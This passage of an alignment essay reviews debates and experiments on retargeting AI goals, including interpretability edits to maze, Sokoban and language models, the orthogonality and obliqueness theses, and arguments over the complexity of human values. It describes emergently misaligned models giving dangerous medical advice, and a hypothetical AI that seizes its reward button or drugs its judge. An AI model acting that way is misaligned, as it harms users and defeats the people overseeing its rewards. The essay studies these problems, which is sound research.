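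They also disagreed about whether someone who could fully read and edit an adult's brain could retarget that person. Shah doubted it would be easy. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, because people already take on very varied goals. For example, one person's job had required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and to moderate online debates. But Wentworth conceded that most people act largely from habit, and that a person whose search was fixed on one target would be single-minded and quite unlike a normal human. A diamond maximizer would change less, because it is already single-minded.

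### Asking a chess program to save its pawns

Another commenter argued that the best optimizers are so specialised that they couldn't be retargeted and remain competitive. Sorting shows how much specialisation can matter. Trying random orders until one is right would eventually sort 20 names, but there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Quicksort, a method designed for sorting, needs about 70 comparisons on average.

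The commenter's main example was Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. It looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. When few pieces are left, it can also look up the result of perfect play in endgame tables. The commenter imagined changing its goal to maximizing the largest number of pawns it has at any point in the game. Taken literally, this goal is achieved before the first move, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. Suppose instead that the goal is to have as many pawns as possible left after move 60.

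The search can stay mostly the same because the program still has to list legal moves, consider the replies and work backwards from the scores, although some shortcuts that rely on the old scores may need retuning. The evaluation function was designed to measure how close a position is to a win, so it is a poor guide to saving pawns. It gives a very high score when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes a queen, which now counts as losing a pawn. The endgame tables have the same fault. For a king and pawn against a lone king, they show whether the pawn can get across and win, when the program would now do better to leave the pawn where it is.

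The program needs an evaluation function because it can't search every line of play to move 60 and count the pawns. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so there are roughly 10¹⁷⁷ ways to play 60 moves on each side. The commenter thought that finding suitable heuristics would probably take an entirely separate learning process. Without one, the retargeted program would be far behind its rivals, as if it had to use an older generation of machine learning methods.

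Wentworth agreed that specialised heuristics are much faster for most tasks, but said that AIs relying on them won't be AGIs and that AGIs pose most of the danger. Another participant added that a retargeted AGI could pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough if it faced little competition or if developers retargeted all the relevant AIs.

The commenter replied that even general minds are much better at some things than others, and that they get good results by building specialised tools. An AI could build such tools by training new systems, as people do. However, training needs a score. A diamond maximizer can weigh diamonds, but an AI pursuing human values would have no comparable measurement. So even if it inherited a general ability to develop heuristics, it might be unable to use that ability for its new goal. This objection is more serious than the one about speed,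 because more computing power wouldn't remove it.

### When the AI has to relearn its heuristics

Stockfish would need a lot of new material if its goal became protecting its pawns, but the edit could still be short. Endgame tables can fill many terabytes, yet a small program can generate them by working backwards from finished positions. To make tables for the new goal, you would change what counts as a good result and run the program again. A learning algorithm as simple to describe as AlphaZero's could produce a new evaluation function through self-play. If the original text included neither the table generator nor the learning algorithm, the edit would have to add both, perhaps tens of kilobytes in total.

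A strict time limit leaves no time to rebuild the tables, so the edit that switches the goal has to contain them and could be terabytes long instead of kilobytes.

Developers could switch the goal by changing the training recipe or by editing the finished weights. With a new recipe, the network learns its heuristics after the goal has changed, so they should suit the new goal, but developers have to pay for the training run and face the inner alignment problem again. Editing the weights sets the goal directly and costs little, but the AI keeps the heuristics it learned for the old goal.

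Retargeting during training, as Wentworth suggests, might combine the advantages. Heuristics formed later would suit the new goal if the training tasks also rewarded it. Another commenter proposed using the tools only to read the goal. If the goal was wrong, developers would restart training with different settings. They might not need to finish each run, because the goal could stabilize before training ended.

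### Can intelligence and values come apart at all?

The debate about search assumes that an AI's goal is at least a distinct thing, even if its heuristics are closely adapted to it. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, questions this in *the obliqueness thesis*. Her target is the orthogonality thesis, which in Bostrom's formulation says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky's strong form says that pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Taylor takes this to imply that

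length of an agent's code ≈ length for its intelligence + length for its goal + a constant.

If the same code for intelligence served both diamonds and human values, retargeting would change only the middle term. Taylor thinks the strong form is false, but she also rejects the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goal. She thinks agents have components that behave partly like beliefs and partly like values, and that these change as the agent becomes more intelligent.

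She argues that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine how to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose a diamond maximizer thinks a mine is equally likely to be rich or poor. Drilling would yield four tonnes of diamond from a rich mine and nothing from a poor one, while digging at the surface would yield one tonne from a rich mine and two from a poor one. The agent expects two tonnes from drilling and one and a half from digging, so it drills.

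A second agent thinks the mine is twice as likely to be rich as poor, but it values diamond from rich mines only half as much. Its expected utilities are

drilling: 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 4/3

digging: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.

Both figures are two-thirds of the first agent's, and the same ratio would hold for any other plan for the mine, so the two agents always make the same choice. But if you put a new goal in the second agent's slot, it will pursue that goal while overestimating how often mines are rich, so the edit would have to correct its beliefs as well.

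Yudkowsky's argument for orthogonality uses beliefs in place of values. He asks us to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty planning to make a lot of paperclips, so a mind that wanted them for their own sake shouldn't either. Taylor basically accepts this, but notes that our beliefs about the aliens would change as we learned more. You could try to retarget a diamond maximizer similarly by making it believe that someone in another universe will create diamonds in proportion to how well people live in this one. The edit would still have to specify what living well means, and the AI might stop holding that belief.

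Taylor also considers logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it proves more theorems. Some statements can't be proved or refuted, so their probabilities are partly arbitrary, as a goal is. But the algorithm doesn't identify these statements in advance, and it keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit those of other statements. If an AI represented the value of outcomes inside such a system, its judgements of value would also change as it reasoned further.

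Her most relevant point for the length of an edit is that values can reuse parts of the machinery an agent thinks with. If an AI reasons with certain mathematical structures, a goal stated in terms of them takes fewer bits. The formula above then no longer holds, but retargeting can require a shorter edit, because any machinery that human values can reuse reduces K(g′|s).

Taylor says her arguments are intuitive, not mathematically rigorous. She guesses that intelligence and values are only about "3 degrees off", so an agent's intelligence nearly determines its values, but admits it isn't clear what question this answers. Wei Dai, another forum participant, replied that alignment matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. He added that proposals such as CEV had already allowed for values that develop with reflection.

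*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts Taylor's argument but disputes the assumption that a simple goal stays stable while an agent reflects without limit. If that assumption is false, s may be impossible to write, whereas Fowler's question is about a case where somebody has already written it.

### Extracting what the AI knows

Even if an AI's goal can't be separated from its heuristics, its knowledge of the world might be recoverable. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that someone could extract this model from the agent's choices.

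The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, any of which the agent can eventually reach from any other. The agent can always see which state the world is in, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then reveal each transition probability p with an error of at most

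√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and you want to learn this probability from the agent. You give it the goal of pressing the button 100 times and having the door open either at most k times or more than k times, and it must choose which with its first action. When k is small, a good agent chooses "more than k", and when k is large, it chooses "at most k". A perfect agent switches at k = 30, so you can infer that the probability is about 30%. For an imperfect agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 201 steps, the formula limits the error to about 0.05.

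Longer goals give a more accurate model, even if the agent often fails. But an agent that only has to bring about the right next state doesn't need a model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract one from its choices. They tested the method in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and decreased as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

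*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to agents that can't see everything. Random choice makes the extracted model less accurate. The proof also requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options could reach half the best possible success rate without knowing anything. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof combines many sequences into one goal.

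The extended result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

These theorems start with an agent that accepts a goal as an input, so they don't show that trained AIs have goal slots. A diamond maximizer might have one goal built in. You could perhaps get around this by offering it diamonds for completing each test goal, as the aliens offer money for paperclips, but the method would work only if the AI believed the offers.

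If the extraction did work, an edit could discard the old goal and planner, keep the world model, and add a new planner and goal. The cost would be

retargeting cost ≤ (length of the extraction program) + (length of a planner) + K(g′|world model) + c.

The extraction program and a simple planner are both short, so this bound could be low even for an AI with no separate part that holds its goal. Richens and colleagues say that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. But a simple planner would start without heuristics, and in a world as complicated as ours it might never finish working out a policy.

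The theorem also takes the list of states as given. In the button example, someone has already decided what counts as a door and when it is open. An edit that extracted a model of the real world would need a way to describe the states in which people's lives go well, so it would still require ontology identification. The extracted model might also be inaccurate about those states. The error bound allows an agent to ignore rare events, and it applies only if the agent can achieve a wide range of goals. A diamond maximizer may not be able to achieve many goals that depend on understanding people.

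## How large a change redirects today's trained models?

Researchers have redirected real networks and recorded how much they had to change, from a single number to a complete new set of weights. Nobody can measure how much a diamond maximizer would have to change to be retargeted, because none exists.

### One number in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that was trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to go to the cheese when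 the cheese was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the path.

While a network runs, it calculates intermediate numbers called activations. This network has 32,768 of them about halfway through, arranged in 128 grids that each roughly map the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids with high values at the location of the cheese. When they set a single activation in one of these grids to 5.5, the network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

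Choosing one of 32,768 activations takes 15 bits and writing its new value takes perhaps 16 more, for a total of about 31 bits plus a little code to apply the change. The network's weights take 112 million bits at 32 bits each.

The edit often failed. Mini and colleagues measured its success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they changed one activation and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the 11 grids. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow a direct path of 20 steps about once in 6,000 attempts, though it might still reach the square by a longer path. The edit worked worst for squares far from the network's usual path to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also have other ways of tracking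 it.

Mini and colleagues also recorded how the network's activations differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the top-right corner attracted the network to that corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

The 31-bit edit seems to change where the network represents the cheese as being, but not how strongly it is attracted to cheese. In another test, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in the 11 grids with activations from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Making the network avoid cheese, or collect something it had never seen, would require a different kind of edit.

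### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search requires a network that searches. Researchers have found something close to search in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in game model or search procedure. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes between boxes and targets, which the network appeared to extend from both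 ends. The plans improved when the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving.

They then tried to change the plans in levels with a short route, which the network would normally take, and a long one. At each square of the short route, they added the activation pattern that their probe associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction they wanted. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

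They tested 200 levels where the player had a choice of routes and 200 where a box had one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of its levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. The edit worked in 56% to 81% of the box levels. Random patterns of a similar size worked in roughly 30% of the player levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

Each pattern consists of 32 numbers, so the two patterns needed for a level take 2,048 bits at 32 bits per number. Identifying a square on the eight-by-eight board takes another six bits. Once the patterns are known, describing a new route takes only a few dozen bits.

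Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network, with about 1.28 million weights, makes its plans. Its activations form 96 grids, and 59 of them hold plans. In some, a high value at a square means that a box there will move right. When the researchers stopped these 59 grids from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

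Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the grids to make the player move differently than it was about to. This worked 99.7% of the time for the grids that pass on the next move, 86.3% for those that hold plans for boxes, and 53.2% for those that hold plans for the player. The last figure is low partly because those grids matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the network's weights. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where routes are short. Some of its weights extend a route by one square at a time, and after these were multiplied by 1.4, the network could maintain longer routes and solved a 40-by-40 level. The number 1.4 takes about 16 bits, and a program that makes this change would also have to list the weights to multiply.

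All these edits changed the network's route or its ability, but it still tried to put boxes on targets. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a forum post about similar experiments, calls retargeting infeasible in the Sokoban environment. One likely reason is that the game has only one kind of goal. The network begins its routes at the boxes and targets it sees, and training never required it to accept any other destination. It has a planner, but not the general-purpose search that Wentworth expects in more capable systems.

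### Language models

For language models, the closest thing to the size of the change needed to retarget them is the program length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured, which doesn't count the model's own weights. They tested three models that had finished the main stage of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but hadn't yet been made into assistants. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the models first scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, a 3,992-bit program raised its English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard quality scale.

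Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs in three ways. The shortest programs give the model a prompt containing a few examples. Longer ones contain training examples and train the model on them before it answers. The longest contain new weights to add to the model. Each program's length includes the script and its data but not standard software libraries. The scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits, so roughly half or more of the 4,358-bit program is ordinary code.

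Further improvement required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, 275 times as long as the one that scored six percentage points lower. Even the largest programs scored hardly any higher. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, reached its best score of 58.4% only with a program of about 50 billion bits. Its weights take 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so this program was about as long as a complete replacement for the model.

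These figures are only upper limits, and the large ones can be especially misleading because training changes so many weights at once. Other researchers have compressed the difference between a model before and after training to about one bit per weight, which would be three billion bits for SmolLM3. But a program that contains the GSM8K training data and repeats the training can reproduce the same kind of difference, and that data takes only about 30 million bits. So an edit that changes every weight can take about a hundredth of a bit per weight to describe.

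Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a much smaller change. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already become an assistant, and changed its weights according to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ.

W is one of the model's tables of weights. U, Σ and V summarise the strongest patterns in W, and a program can calculate them from it. Each P is a fixed table of random numbers, which a program can regenerate from a short seed. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to vₙ. Many weight tables can share these numbers, so a handful of numbers can change weights throughout the model.

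With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), the model scored 91% on the GSM8K set of maths problems. The size of the improvement is unclear because Morris and colleagues give the original model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in a table that takes its baseline from earlier work. The improvement is clearer across six sets of maths problems, which include GSM8K and harder sets. The original model averaged 40.3%, the model with 13 trained numbers averaged 50.1%, and a model with all 7.6 billion weights trained averaged 55.2%. Training 208 bits therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain in average score that full training did.

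The training method made a large difference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns which ones were right. When it instead learned to copy worked solutions, changing 13 numbers raised its score only to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains a lot of irrelevant detail, which the model has to absorb because nothing marks it as irrelevant. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit, but that bit is relevant to the task. Finding a 208-bit edit with reinforcement learning still took a lot of training and required an answer key. On GSM8K, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time. That gave 90,000 attempts and at most 90,000 bits of marks. Each attempt could be up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

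Morris and colleagues doubt that 13 numbers could teach a model mathematics. They suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems before. Llama models, from another developer, needed about 10 times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones, which suggests that larger AIs don't need larger edits. The experiments covered only mathematics.

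| Network and result | Weights, in bits | Change, in bits | One bit of change for every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network, partly redirected | 112 million | 31 | 3.6 million bits of weights |
| Olmo3-32B, 72.2% on GSM8K | 512 billion | 4,358 | 117 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 91% on GSM8K | 122 billion | 208 | 586 million |
| SmolLM3, 58.4% on GSM8K | 48 billion | 50 billion | 1 |

The counts in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the figure for Olmo3-32B includes the script that makes the change, while those for the maze network and Qwen cover only the altered numbers. Adding a few thousand bits of code to the latter two would make the comparison fairer, and both would still be a negligible fraction of the weights.

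### Bad code, bad advice and elephants

Experiments on emergent misalignment, which researchers began to report in 2025, are closer to the question of retargeting than school maths, which has little to do with values. Researchers train a language model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, and the model then also behaves badly in subjects outside that training. It may give false medical advice or praise Hitler. Often one or a few directions in the model's activations control much of this behaviour.

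The training data is only about code, and it fits both a model that is careless about security and one that is malicious in general. The change may have been broad because the model already has a general concept of bad behaviour, and moving towards it takes a smaller adjustment than learning to behave badly in code and well everywhere else. If so, a small change could also make a model behave better in many subjects at once.

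The small size of a direction for goodness doesn't show that goodness takes only a few kilobytes to specify, because the direction has an effect only through the weights that act on it. The same is true of the direction for "elephant", which would mean nothing to an alien. The weights connect goodness to honesty, injury, promises and whatever else the model has learned about it, and the direction only strengthens or weakens the result.

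An untrained network is in much the same position as the alien. Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights, and the best score they reached on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pre-trained copy. The short programs had worked on the pre-trained copy because pre-training had already put the necessary information into the weights. In its knowledge of people, a diamond maximizer that had learned only physics and mining would be more like the copy with random weights than the pre-trained one.

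Vergara-Browne and colleagues also prove a simple relation between the two cases:

length without the model ≤ length with the model + K(weights) + c.

Someone who doesn't have the model can always include its weights in the program. Ordinary compression reduces Olmo3-32B's weights by about a fifth, to roughly 400 billion bits. The same maths score therefore takes at most 4,358 bits for someone who has the model and at most about 400 billion for someone who doesn't. The second limit is probably far too high, since most of the weights have nothing to do with school maths. We don't know how many of the weights a model needs for its concept of goodness.

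Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also shortens the edits needed later. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed an edit of about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. Afterwards, lengthening the edit beyond 10,000 bits barely improved the score. This may be partly because the developers had included training data for this task. Information added to the model during training doesn't have to be in the edit, so a short edit can be the last part of a long specification.

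### The documents developers train towards

Some developers publish a document describing how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Each of these two is tens of thousands of words long.

A text of 30,000 words, at six characters a word including spaces, takes 180,000 bytes or 1.44 million bits. That is close to the size of the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on school maths. It could be much shorter for someone who has a language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress their training examples by using the model's own predictions, so a passage costs

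−log₂ P(passage)

bits, where P is the probability that the model gives it. A word that the model considers 50% likely costs one bit, and one that it considers 1% likely costs nearly seven. If the model needs about one bit per character for ordinary English, the whole document takes about 180,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes. This is more than 4,000 times less than the 100 megabytes that the essay with the zoo comparison gave as its low estimate for human values.

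The document can be short partly because, like a parenting manual, it relies on what its reader has already learned. Such documents also don't have to settle everything that a diamond maximizer's replacement goal would, because developers revise them and people still supervise the systems they are written for.

The document also has to affect what the model does. One method is to have the model answer questions, judge its answers against the document, and train it on the judgements. The program for this might not be much longer than the document, because the training loop could be fairly short. The document's length doesn't indicate how much computation the training takes. Good conduct also has no answer key, as school maths does, so people or a model interpreting the document have to judge the answers, and the model being trained learns from any mistakes they make.

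### Redirected behaviour and replaced goals

A high score on a test doesn't show that an AI will pursue a new goal as reliably as its old one. For example, during the maze network's training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" led to almost the same behaviour, so its reward couldn't show which it had learned, or that it had learned some of each. Only moving the cheese revealed the difference. Someone who checks an edit only in familiar situations could similarly miss that the AI hasn't fully adopted the new goal.

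The Sokoban network has a less obvious version of it. In training, it lost 0.1 points for every step, and it tends to choose short routes. This preference is a side effect of how the network plans rather than a goal of saving steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that its plans represent length. The network extends all its routes at the same speed, and it usually takes the shorter one because that one connects to the target first. By interfering with this timing, the researchers made the network take the longer of two routes.

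*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* comes closer to replacing a goal. It describes retraining a small agent while changing as few weights as possible, which located small groups of weights that determine which rewards the agent maximizes. Editing those weights would affect what the agent pursues, whereas the 31-bit edit to the maze network affected where it represented the cheese. However, this is still a toy agent choosing among rewards that somebody designed for it.

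Edits also differ in whether they last. Bush and colleagues had to add their "never" pattern again at every step to keep the network off the short route. A program can do this automatically, so the repetition takes no more bits, but the network still computes its old plan. An AI that could examine itself might notice the interference and remove it. The 13 numbers trained by Morris and colleagues can be merged into the weights, which leaves no separate correction to remove, but the team tested only whether the model solved maths problems.

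More testing would help, but the results would apply only to situations like the ones tested. If an edited model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about three in 1,000. That limit doesn't cover situations of a different kind, and an AI powerful enough to turn planets into diamond would create many of those itself. Emergent misalignment shows how much a narrow test can miss even now. Someone who checked the retrained model only on programming tasks would find that it wrote insecure code, as intended, and wouldn't learn that its medical advice had become dangerous.

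## Does a complex target make alignment hard?

Arguments about whether alignment is hard often conflate three questions: how many bits it takes to specify a goal, whether developers can make an AI pursue that goal, and whether they can check that it does. An AI given a new goal could pass every test its developers think of and still pursue a different one.

A target's complexity does not determine how hard it is to install in an AI. Nobody can write by hand the long rule needed to recognise cats in photographs, but a network can learn one from examples, a comparison MIRI used in its 2017 technical agenda. The definition of diamond fits on one line, yet nobody knows how to make an AI maximize diamond. Checking which target an AI has is a separate problem, because two AIs might both make diamonds while people supervise them even if only one would continue afterwards.

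### A wish for a rescue

The argument that complex values make alignment hard comes partly from a 2007 parable, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In it, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The device doesn't understand English, so you can only show it a photograph of your mother and make a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air, far from the centre.

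The device multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability by the chance that time doesn't reset. Suppose there is a one in 10 chance that a firefighter carries her 20 metres away, and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. If time escapes a reset once in a billion tries at 20 metres and once in 10 at 100 metres, the weights are

rescue: 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁰

explosion: 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷.

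The explosion becomes a thousand times more likely than the rescue, because distance was all you asked for.

If you rule out explosions, your mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each correction records one of your judgements, and there are far too many possible outcomes to cover this way. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He adds that the judgements a person would make have a finite, but not necessarily small, Kolmogorov complexity.

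He later listed the complexity of value among five theses that seemed to imply a "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness", meaning a large but finite amount of extra work to make an AI safe. In a 2017 talk, Soares gave the example of the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room because its instruction to fill a cauldron omits everything else Mickey Mouse cares about. He said the critical work was mostly designing a process that learns the right objective and connecting the AI's search to that objective. The older argument therefore covered both specifying the target and getting an AI to pursue it.

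### A value function that answers questions

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the same forum, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made specifying the target much easier. He distinguished an AI that understands human values from a value function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is, because an AI might understand our values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent.

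Barnett thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, was well on the way to being such a function. It usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what users meant, even when their words were ambiguous. He expected that people would soon be able to describe or show outcomes to a later model and use it as an adequate "human value function", meaning one that judged outcomes about as well as a person does. He wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone at MIRI had expected advanced AIs to misunderstand human values.

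Soares recalled that people had always expected an AI to be able to read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care about those values. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early, and said this had changed some of their models. Barnett suspects that the timing matters a great deal, because if AIs had learned to understand language only shortly before they became generally intelligent, it would have been too late to use that ability for alignment.

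The two sides also disagree about how to read an older essay by Bensinger, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In the essay, programmers write an AI's goal before they fully understand human values. The AI later understands those values very well but still pursues the goal as written. Barnett points out that this AI cares intensely about the goal it was given and is indifferent only to what the programmers meant by it. On this reading, writing the right goal was a large part of the problem. The passages he quotes support his account of the history, because they repeatedly present specifying the goal as difficult in itself.

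His technical claim is weaker because he uses two standards for the function. He defines the problem as specifying a utility function that an AI can safely optimize, but then accepts one that judges about as well as a person. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that such a function rates as excellent. Somebody who asks it about 10 plans will almost certainly never see this mistake. An AI that searches a billion plans for the highest score will find about a thousand of these disasters, and could easily choose one.

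Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and notes that Yudkowsky's parable was about the judgements "you would make". But those judgements are about what really happens to your mother, whereas a language model judges a description, which may leave out whatever makes the plan a disaster. An Arbital page that Barnett cites describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. According to the page, this function might be much shorter than a direct statement of human values, but as of 2017 nobody had proposed a formal version that withstood initial criticism. GPT-4 performs part of this function by evaluating outcomes that somebody has already described in words.

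### Making an AI care about a function

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his parable saying that it had always been about the complexity of human values, not about what a superintelligence could predict or understand. He wrote that this complexity matters because it determines how much information has to go into the AI's goals.

In the comments, Barnett claimed that with a ready-made value function, developers would only have to make an AI care about that function, which is easier than making it care about something as complex as human values. He thought the function might be complicated inside, but a reference to it would be simple because developers could connect it to the AI directly. Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes wouldn't change how much has to get inside the AI. It might simplify some approaches, he said, but they would still fail because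 nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal.

Both can be right about the length, since K(g′|s) can be small even when K(g′) is enormous. But a short reference to the function doesn't make the AI want what the function describes.

In the same comment, Yudkowsky also objected that a function has to exist physically. Suppose it is a person who presses a button to show approval. An AI that investigates what controls the button will discover that it could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Both are perfectly good ways to achieve the AI's goal.

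How serious this is depends on how the AI uses the function. Suppose the judge would now score the predicted outcome of honest work at 0.8, and the button would later show the same score. The judge would now score the predicted outcome of seizing the button at 0, but the button would afterwards show 1. An AI that ranks plans by the judge's present scores for their outcomes will do the work, while an AI that ranks them by what the button will show will seize the button. Standard AIXI, which maximizes future reward, has the dangerous design. Replacing u in its formula with a function of outcomes gives the safer one.

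Barnett's direct connection is plausible for an AI with a goal slot, provided the AI can describe predicted outcomes to the judge fully and in terms the judge understands. Yudkowsky's button is more like training with rewards. As long as the AI can't reach the button, both ways of ranking plans lead to the same behaviour, so the rewards can't determine which one it learns.

Barnett replied that the difficulty of making an AI care did not rebut his narrower point that specifying the target seemed easier than the parable suggests. He also thought people could probably keep control of the judge, because evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it, and because tools with no goals of their own could help people monitor an AI and reward it accurately. Yudkowsky objected that Barnett was criticising a 2007 post with ideas from years later. He said the post shows only that you can't say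 what you want by imposing crisp physical conditions on the world. Barnett accepted that claim and said he was disputing the broader conclusions people had drawn from it. Barnett and Yudkowsky never settled whether people could keep control of a judge once the AI was much more capable than people.

Another commenter doubted that knowing and caring are as separate as Yudkowsky's note implies, and thought that values were far from the hardest thing people try to teach an AI. A simple program can turn a language model's text into actions, and current models usually act properly when asked, so in that sense they already care. This is a fair reason to count good conduct as evidence about what a model cares about, but mostly for situations like those where people have observed it.

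### An unlikely accident or a hard thing to point at

One participant in the discussion under the parable separated two arguments from the complexity of value. The first, which could be called the accident argument, is that an AGI will get its values from some process, and if developers can't steer that process, it will probably favour simple goals. Human values aren't simple, so they are unlikely to come up by accident. The second, the pointing argument, is that complex values are harder to point at, so making an AI pursue them takes more work. Barnett's challenge is aimed at the pointing argument, because a short reference can pick out something very complicated. The accident argument doesn't depend on how hard pointing is.

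But the accident argument hardly needs complexity, as another participant replied. If a goal takes N bits to specify and the process chooses those bits at random, the chance of getting the right goal is

2⁻ᴺ.

An uncontrolled process would hit a 30-bit goal about once in a billion tries and a 300-bit goal about once in 2 × 10⁹⁰, so developers who get one attempt will miss either way. A one-line definition of diamond has about 100 characters. At one bit per character, it would come up about once in 10³⁰ tries, so an uncontrolled process would fail to produce a diamond maximizer as surely as it would fail to produce an AI with human values.

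The chance would still be tiny if a range of goals were acceptable. If a trillion different versions of the 300-bit goal were good enough, it would be about one in 2 × 10⁷⁸.

Complexity matters more when developers have partial control. If they can set k of the N bits and the rest are random, the chance is

2⁻⁽ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁾.

Developers who can set 290 bits will hit any target up to 290 bits long. They will hit a 300-bit target about once in 1,000 tries and a 400-bit target about once in 10³³. The participant who distinguished the two arguments suggested that some properties, such as whether an AI is ambitious or easily satisfied, might be easier to control than others. An AI with our values would probably be ambitious, so making AIs more ambitious might improve the odds of an aligned one by half a bit, or a factor of about 1.4, which is negligible compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰.

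The participant who had objected to the accident argument also doubted that its premises describe real AI development. Developers routinely get machines to compute extremely complicated functions by training them, which selects weights that fit a great deal of data rather than drawing bits at random. Chance, or a preference for simplicity, then determines only which of the goals that fit the data equally well the AI ends up with. For the maze-solving network, those goals included reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner, and choosing between these two takes one bit. For an AGI that will face situations unlike anything in its training, the choice could take a great many bits, and nobody knows how to count them. Both participants agreed that the real difficulty is getting a function to serve as the AI's values.

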